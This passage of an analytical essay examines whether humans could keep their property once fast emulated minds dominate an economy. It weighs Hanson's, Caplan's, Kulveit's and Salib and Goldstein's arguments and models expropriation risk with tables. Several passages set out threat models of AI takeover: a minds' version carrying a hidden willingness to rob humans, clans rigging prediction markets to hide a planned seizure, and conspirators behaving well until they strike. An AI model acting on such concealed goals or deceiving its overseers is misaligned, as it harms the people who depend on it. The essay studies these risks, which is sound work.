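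Even if emulations gave humans all 100 in the first month, humans would receive at most 156 over three months of peace. They could expect 168 if they fought immediately. If income doubled every month, fighting would pay off after two months instead of three. Humans might therefore start a war that destroyed a fifth of everything, even if the emulations were sincere when they made their promises.

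A constitution could give humans a permanent veto over changes to property law, much as the vote gave workers a lasting say. But nineteenth-century workers could also strike and riot, and the army that might have suppressed them recruited from their families. Humans who relied on emulated police to enforce their veto would have no similar power.

A promise is more credible if breaking it hurts the side that made it. Hanson hopes that courts and banks shared by humans and emulations would ensure this. These institutions would help most if they were in place before humans lost the power to insist on them.

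### States that no longer need people

A second theory is that governments respect ordinary people's property because they depend on those people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states have served their citizens largely because they needed them for labour, taxes and military service. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders or join a coup.

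Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken each form of dependence. If machines produce most output, the state can fund itself by taxing machines. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders to fire on civilians, and better surveillance could stop protests before they start. If AI drafts and interprets the law, people may no longer understand the rules they live under. This could all happen without machines planning a takeover, because firms and governments that kept relying on people would lose out to those that did not.

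The theory implies that if a government supported its citizens through taxes on capital, it would gain power over them, and they would lose the power they had from funding it. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, therefore urges governments to pass such taxes while they still have a reason to look after their citizens.

The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and pay less attention to everyone else. But oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026) concludes that the harm resources do to development may be less widespread than once thought, depending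 on the measure used. Norway is a hopeful example for anyone who wants to settle the rules in advance, but its government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so the example does not show how a state would treat people it did not need at all.

Pensioners are a better counterexample, since they do little paid work and do not serve as soldiers. But they vote in large numbers, and their children work and serve in the army. A government that stopped paying pensions would anger workers, who would then have to support their parents and who expect pensions themselves. The state's dependence on workers may protect pensioners indirectly. Biological humans would have the same protection only while enough emulations cared what happened to them.

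Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about AI with no human past. With emulations, the state would still depend on minds that worked, paid taxes and served in the police, and that remembered growing up as citizens. Their theory then predicts that the government would serve emulations. That might suit humans who owned the same kinds of property as emulations did. Humans who lived on public payments would be at much greater risk, because few emulations would depend on the same programme.

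Another criticism is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). Long interruptions would give voters time to notice that they were losing influence and to respond. In an economy that doubled every month, they would have very little time to do so.

### Giving artificial minds rights

If a shared legal system protects owners, one way to protect human property is to bring artificial minds into that system. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They write about AI whose goals conflict with human goals, but their reasoning also applies to emulations whose interests conflict with those of human owners.

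They first consider a case where the law treats AI systems purely as property. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If one side attacks while the other is peaceful, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Punishment would not deter the AIs, because they already expect their owners to switch them off or reprogram them.

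A treaty against attacking would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it, but courts can enforce small trades. In the model, each side gains 3 from each trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than 5,000, the most it could have won by attacking. Property rights let each side keep what it earns, and the right to sue stops trading partners from destroying each other.

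Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade encourages peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But trade does not always protect traders. Uganda's Asians had the rights that Salib and Goldstein recommend until the government took those rights away.

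Salib and Goldstein partly acknowledge their model's weaknesses. In an earlier draft, they say that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even with contract rights. If each side expects the other to attack, neither gains by staying peaceful, so rights help only if both sides trust that trade will continue. The calculation of 1,667 trades also gives future gains the same weight as present ones. If each trade had more than a 0.06 per cent chance of being the last, the expected gains from trading would be less than 5,000. Peace also requires that nobody can predict the final trade, because if both sides know when trade will end, each has a reason to attack just before the other does.

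The most serious objection is that trade with humans might stop being worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour became worthless and AIs had already bought the resources they wanted, the AIs would do best to seize whatever humans had left. They hope that humans will remain useful even to far more capable machines. If computer chips are scarce, for example, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers, because human labour doesn't use chips. This would not work if energy were the scarce resource, because people need energy to live and would use it less efficiently than AIs.

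Emulations would need chips, energy, and land for power stations, so they would probably compete with humans for at least one scarce input. Renting from humans would give them little reason to remain peaceful, because an emulation that rents a human's land benefits only from the land and would save the rent by seizing it.

Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI a right to reproduce, because a large group of cooperating copies might no longer benefit from respecting human rights. Shulman's superorganisms would be such a group. Banning copying would avoid this risk, but it would also prevent the growth that was supposed to make humans rich. In the forum discussion *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asks whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. One author replies that this depends partly on whether humans keep an advantage in producing something, and on Baumol's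 cost disease.

guive offers an argument that would still work if humans had nothing to sell. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution, seize the roughly $1 trillion of non-federal wealth in Alaska and easily win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. Like Hanson, he expects a similar fear to protect humans from AIs. He admits that this would not restrain a single dominant AI or a group with superhuman powers of coordination. It might also fail if AIs could agree that only AIs have property rights, which he thinks is more likely if humans deny them rights and so give them a common cause.

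Alaska is a weak test, because Alaskans also share a government, an army and many family ties with other Americans. Russia and Uganda are harder cases for guive's argument. Both seizures severely damaged the economy, as he would predict, but the prospect of that damage did not prevent them. Lenin brought back private trade within a few years but did not return the nobles' land. Uganda did return many properties, but most owners waited about twenty years. Emulations that made the same mistake might also restore secure property rights once they saw the damage, and still leave the former human owners with nothing.

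## How far ahead could humans predict their survival?

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through almost 250 subjective years in the 90 days that Idi Amin gave Uganda's Asians to leave, so a danger that seemed remote to emulations could reach humans within three months. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan supposed that each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, and concluded that the risk in each human year would be around 40 per cent.

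### What the 40 per cent depends on

To keep their property for a year, humans have to get through every generation of emulations in that year. If there are n generations and each brings a chance p of expropriation, the risk for the year is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Caplan's answer requires about 100 generations, since a 0.5 per cent risk in each gives a total risk of 1 − 0.995^100, or 39 per cent. He says only that emulations experience millennia in a human year. If a generation lasts 30 subjective years, emulations would have to run at 3,000 times human speed to fit 100 generations into a human year. At the 1,000 times that Hanson takes as typical, only about 33 generations would pass, and the risk would be 15 per cent.

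| Speed relative to humans | 30-year generations per calendar year | Yearly risk at 0.1% per generation | At 0.5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3.3 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 times | 33 | 3.3% | 15% | 49% |
| 3,000 times | 100 | 9.5% | 39% | 87% |
| 10,000 times | 333 | 28% | 81% | 99.9% |

It is also unclear what would count as a generation. Most new emulations would be copies of adults, and Hanson expects a working life to last about a subjective century. If a new generation began only when all the workers had been replaced, there would be ten generations a year at 1,000 times human speed, and the yearly risk would fall to 5 per cent.

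Nobody has evidence for the 0.5 per cent, but Caplan chose it to show how a small risk accumulates, and he is right that it does. If emulations run at 1,000 times human speed and have 30-year generations, humans would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping their property for 40 years only if the risk of losing it were below about 1 in 12,700 per generation, compared with Caplan's 1 in 200.

However, he claims too much in a later exchange on Econlib, writing that his argument implies humans "are likely to be wiped out" a year into the era. Even on his own numbers, the risk doesn't reach one half until nearly 17 months in. His calculation was also about expropriation, and people who lose their property may survive if someone supports them.

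### Whether the chance stays the same

The hazard rate is the chance that a disaster happens in one unit of time if it has not happened yet. Caplan's calculation holds this rate at 0.5 per cent per generation, but in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* he expects it to rise, because emulations would stop identifying with humans within a few generations.

The risk could also fall. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) summarizes Assadi's argument as being that property rights are a stable way to coordinate. If so, each generation that respects human property gives the next one more reason to expect that others will respect it too. But the same reasoning allows for a sudden collapse, even after a long peaceful record, because once enough clans expect the others to stop respecting human claims, each has less to lose by doing the same.

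A third possibility is that the danger is fixed from the start, but humans do not know how large it is. In the superorganisms that Shulman describes, fresh copies of one tested version keep replacing the old ones. Much the same mind faces much the same choice in each generation, so the generations are not independent trials. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the tested version would never rob humans, and a 5 per cent chance that it has a hidden willingness to do so, with a one-in-ten chance of acting on it in each generation. The risk in the first generation is 0.5 per cent, as in Caplan's example, but the total risk over all generations can never exceed 5 per cent.

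The table compares these four patterns at 1,000 times human speed, with 33 generations in one year and 67 in two. Each pattern starts at 0.5 per cent.

| How the chance changes | Risk over 1 year | Over 2 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 15% | 29% | 99.9% |
| Falls by a twentieth each generation | 7.8% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Rises by a twentieth each generation | 33% | 93% | Nearly 100% |
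| 5% chance of a hidden danger, otherwise none | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Over one year the patterns differ by a factor of seven. Over 40 years, loss is nearly certain under one and humans are probably safe under the other. A human planning for old age therefore needs to know how the chance of loss would change over time, which can't be inferred from the size of the first generation's risk. The falling pattern is also hard to sustain, because the chance has to keep shrinking while humans lose bargaining power.

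### Which clock to use

Counting generations makes sense if the danger comes from emulations growing apart from humans. Other dangers would depend on calendar time. For example, a human parliament might provoke a revolt by voting for a heavy tax on copies, and it would hold that vote on the same date however fast emulations thought.

Dangers from economic change, such as rising rents or a shrinking human share of wealth, would depend more on how many times the economy had doubled than on how many years had passed. A 0.5 per cent risk per doubling gives a yearly risk of 5.8 per cent if the economy doubles every month, and 0.5 per cent if it doubles every year. Slower growth therefore lowers the yearly risk of this kind but does not change the risk per generation.

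Economic slumps might set another timescale for the risk to humans. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that each past era had a major cycle lasting about a third of its doubling time: ice ages for foragers, the rise and fall of empires for farmers, and business cycles for industry. He tentatively suggests a cycle of about a week for emulations, but calls this kind of inference crude because it rests on three data points. If each weekly slump brought a 0.5 per cent chance that emulations would turn on human creditors, the yearly risk would be about 23 per cent.

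Emulations would experience time at different rates. Age of Em's *Introduction* gives a plausible range from a million times slower than humans to a million times faster, with bosses and software engineers running faster than other workers. Hanson also expects typical speeds to rise early in the era and fall later. At a million times human speed, a 30-year generation would last 16 minutes, and a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriation in each generation would make it almost certain within two weeks.

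That conclusion is hard to believe, because thinking faster does not make trucks or soldiers move faster. A fast clan could spend subjective centuries planning to take a power station and still need days to reach it. But shares, loans and land titles are computer records, which whoever controlled the registry could change in a moment. Humans might therefore lose their portfolios much faster than their homes. Retired emulations, running at human speed or below, would face roughly the same timetable, so they too would have to worry about many generations of faster minds.

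Humans could also be casualties of conflicts they had no part in. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* lists possible conflicts between emulation cities, between fast and slow emulations, and between rich and poor clans. These would add to the risk of a deliberate attack on humans. For instance, three independent dangers of 5 per cent a year make a combined risk of about 14 per cent a year.

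### Where Hanson's forecast stops

Hanson answered Caplan's calculation on Overcoming Bias by saying that he had offered a reasonable hope and few guarantees, and that even if humans survived the year or two of the emulation era, he could say little about what came next. Caplan then asked him whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why. Hanson did not identify an error in his reply, but he did not need to, because Caplan's calculation is compatible with a reasonable hope. If the chance of humans losing their property stayed at 0.5 per cent per generation and emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, humans would have a 71 per cent chance of keeping their property for two years. The two economists disagree much less about those two years than they make it sound.

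The limit of a year or two comes mainly from counting the doublings in past eras. Hanson reaches a similar figure in another post on Overcoming Bias by asking when software written in the usual way would match human abilities. Judging from past progress, he estimates this would take two to four centuries at present growth rates, or about 20 doublings of the economy. If emulations arrived halfway there, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. That might rise to 20 doublings if half of the emulation economy's growth came from making more emulations rather than from innovation.

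A reader has since commented that the post has aged badly. Recent progress in AI does make Hanson's estimate of the remaining work look far too long. If such software arrived sooner, the emulation era would be shorter or might not happen at all, and Hanson's hope for humans would cover less time.

Nobody knows what would end the era. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) suggests that someone might cause a catastrophe or build a superintelligent AI, or that something stranger might happen. Hanson speculates that two innovations, perhaps a language for expressing brain states and better markets for pooling beliefs, would spread during the middle of the era and make the next one possible. In past eras, such innovations did not change the growth rate at the time, so humans who watched only growth figures would miss them.

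For a woman of 45 who expects to live another 40 years, the emulation era would take up between 2.5 and 5 per cent of her remaining life. In the era after it, the economy might double in hours, according to Age of Em. If that era also lasted ten doublings, and each took six hours, it would end in two and a half days. She could live through several such eras, but Hanson forecasts only the emulation era. If she had a 10 per cent risk of dying in each era, her chance of surviving ten would be about one in three. In a talk on the book, Hanson told his audience to worry less about whether emulations would let humans retire in peace than about not knowing what would follow.

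A slow emulation would have a more extreme version of the same problem. Slate Star Codex gives the example of one with $10 in savings, in a world where running at human speed costs $100 a year and bonds pay 1 per cent. It could live on its 10 cents of annual interest forever by running at a thousandth of human speed. But it would experience less than nine hours per calendar year, and a war among faster minds would probably kill it within a few subjective minutes.

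Hanson does not claim much certainty even about events within the era. Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on aleph.se, quotes him as giving the exact scenario well under one chance in a thousand, but expecting the book to be a useful guide to at least 30 per cent of future situations if its main assumptions hold. He is also not mainly trying to forecast human survival. Asked on Econlib to rate possible futures out of ten, he gave 5 to one that reaches emulations and 4.9 to the same future if biological humans die out a year later. This appalled Caplan, and Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is a huge harm when the whole future is at stake. But his book gives little help to people who want to know whether they will be alive in 30 years.

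### Being safe without knowing it

Humans could be safe and have no way to know it. In the example of the hidden danger, there is a 95 per cent chance that emulations would never take anything from humans. People in that safe world would see the same peaceful first weeks as people in the dangerous one.

A peaceful record would reassure humans only slowly. To reject a constant 0.5 per cent chance of a seizure per generation at 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 600 generations without one, which would take 18 years at 1,000 times human speed. The era would have ended long before then. Confirming a risk of 1 in 12,700 per generation, low enough to make a 40-year retirement fairly safe, would take more than 1,100 years. Humans could rule out larger dangers sooner. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the hidden danger exists, and that it would cause a seizure in one generation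 out of ten. Seven months without a seizure would lower the probability that it exists to about 0.7 per cent, assuming the dangerous minds were not waiting to act.

Prices might provide evidence of danger sooner than a historical record. Lenders who expect to lose their property ask for higher interest, so a rise in interest rates could be a warning. But in an economy that doubles every 30 days, lenders would already be doubling their money every month, a continuous rate of about 69 per cent a month. A 15 per cent yearly risk of losing everything would add only about 1.4 percentage points. Shortening the doubling time from 30 days to 29 would add about 2.4 points, even if the risk of expropriation stayed the same. And once emulations did most of the lending, rates would mainly reflect the risks to emulations.

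A cleaner signal would come from comparing the prices of two 30-day loans to the same borrower, one repayable only to a biological human and the other to anyone. The difference would show how secure traders thought human claims were over the next month. Thirty days is 82 subjective years for an emulation running at the typical speed, so few traders would offer a meaningful price for a promise lasting a human decade.

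Insurance prices could understate the risk to humans, because a policy is worth less when courts are less likely to enforce it. Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is 15 per cent, but courts would enforce only one payout in ten, since emulations that cancelled human property would probably cancel human insurance policies too. A policy promising $100 would then be worth $1.50, and someone who took the premium as the probability of disaster would put it at 1.5 per cent.

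Hanson prefers prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability. He expects emulations to use them widely. Unlike human traders, emulated ones could collect their winnings even if every human were dead. But a clan preparing a seizure could bet heavily against it to keep the price low, and its losses might be small compared with what it hoped to take. Even an accurate price could encourage a seizure. If the price jumped to 40 per cent, clans that had been afraid to act alone would learn that others might join them.

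Humans could instead watch whether their emulation tenants paid rent on time, whether courts treated humans fairly, and whether new contracts still recognised human owners. Repeated small violations would be a useful warning. Good treatment would be weaker evidence, because conspirators would have reason to keep paying rent until the day of the seizure. Surveys of emulations' attitudes would go out of date almost at once, since a report published a month after the interviews would describe people from nearly three generations earlier.

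Even a reliable warning might come while humans were asleep, and emulations at the typical speed would have 333 subjective days to act during eight hours of human sleep. Humans could instruct a fund in advance to sell when a price crossed some threshold, but the fund would have nothing safe to buy if every human claim were in danger. An emulation acting for humans could react in time, as long as it stayed loyal to them when other emulations did not.

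These indicators would take time to set up, and the start of the era might come as a surprise. Hanson expects people to see it coming if the last technology to arrive is scanning or cheap computers, but not if it is models of brain cells. He told MIT IDE that the change could happen within five years once it began, and advised people to arrange assets or insurance beforehand instead of waiting for clear signs. He also suggested that parents consider teaching their children to be willing to emigrate to the new civilisation.
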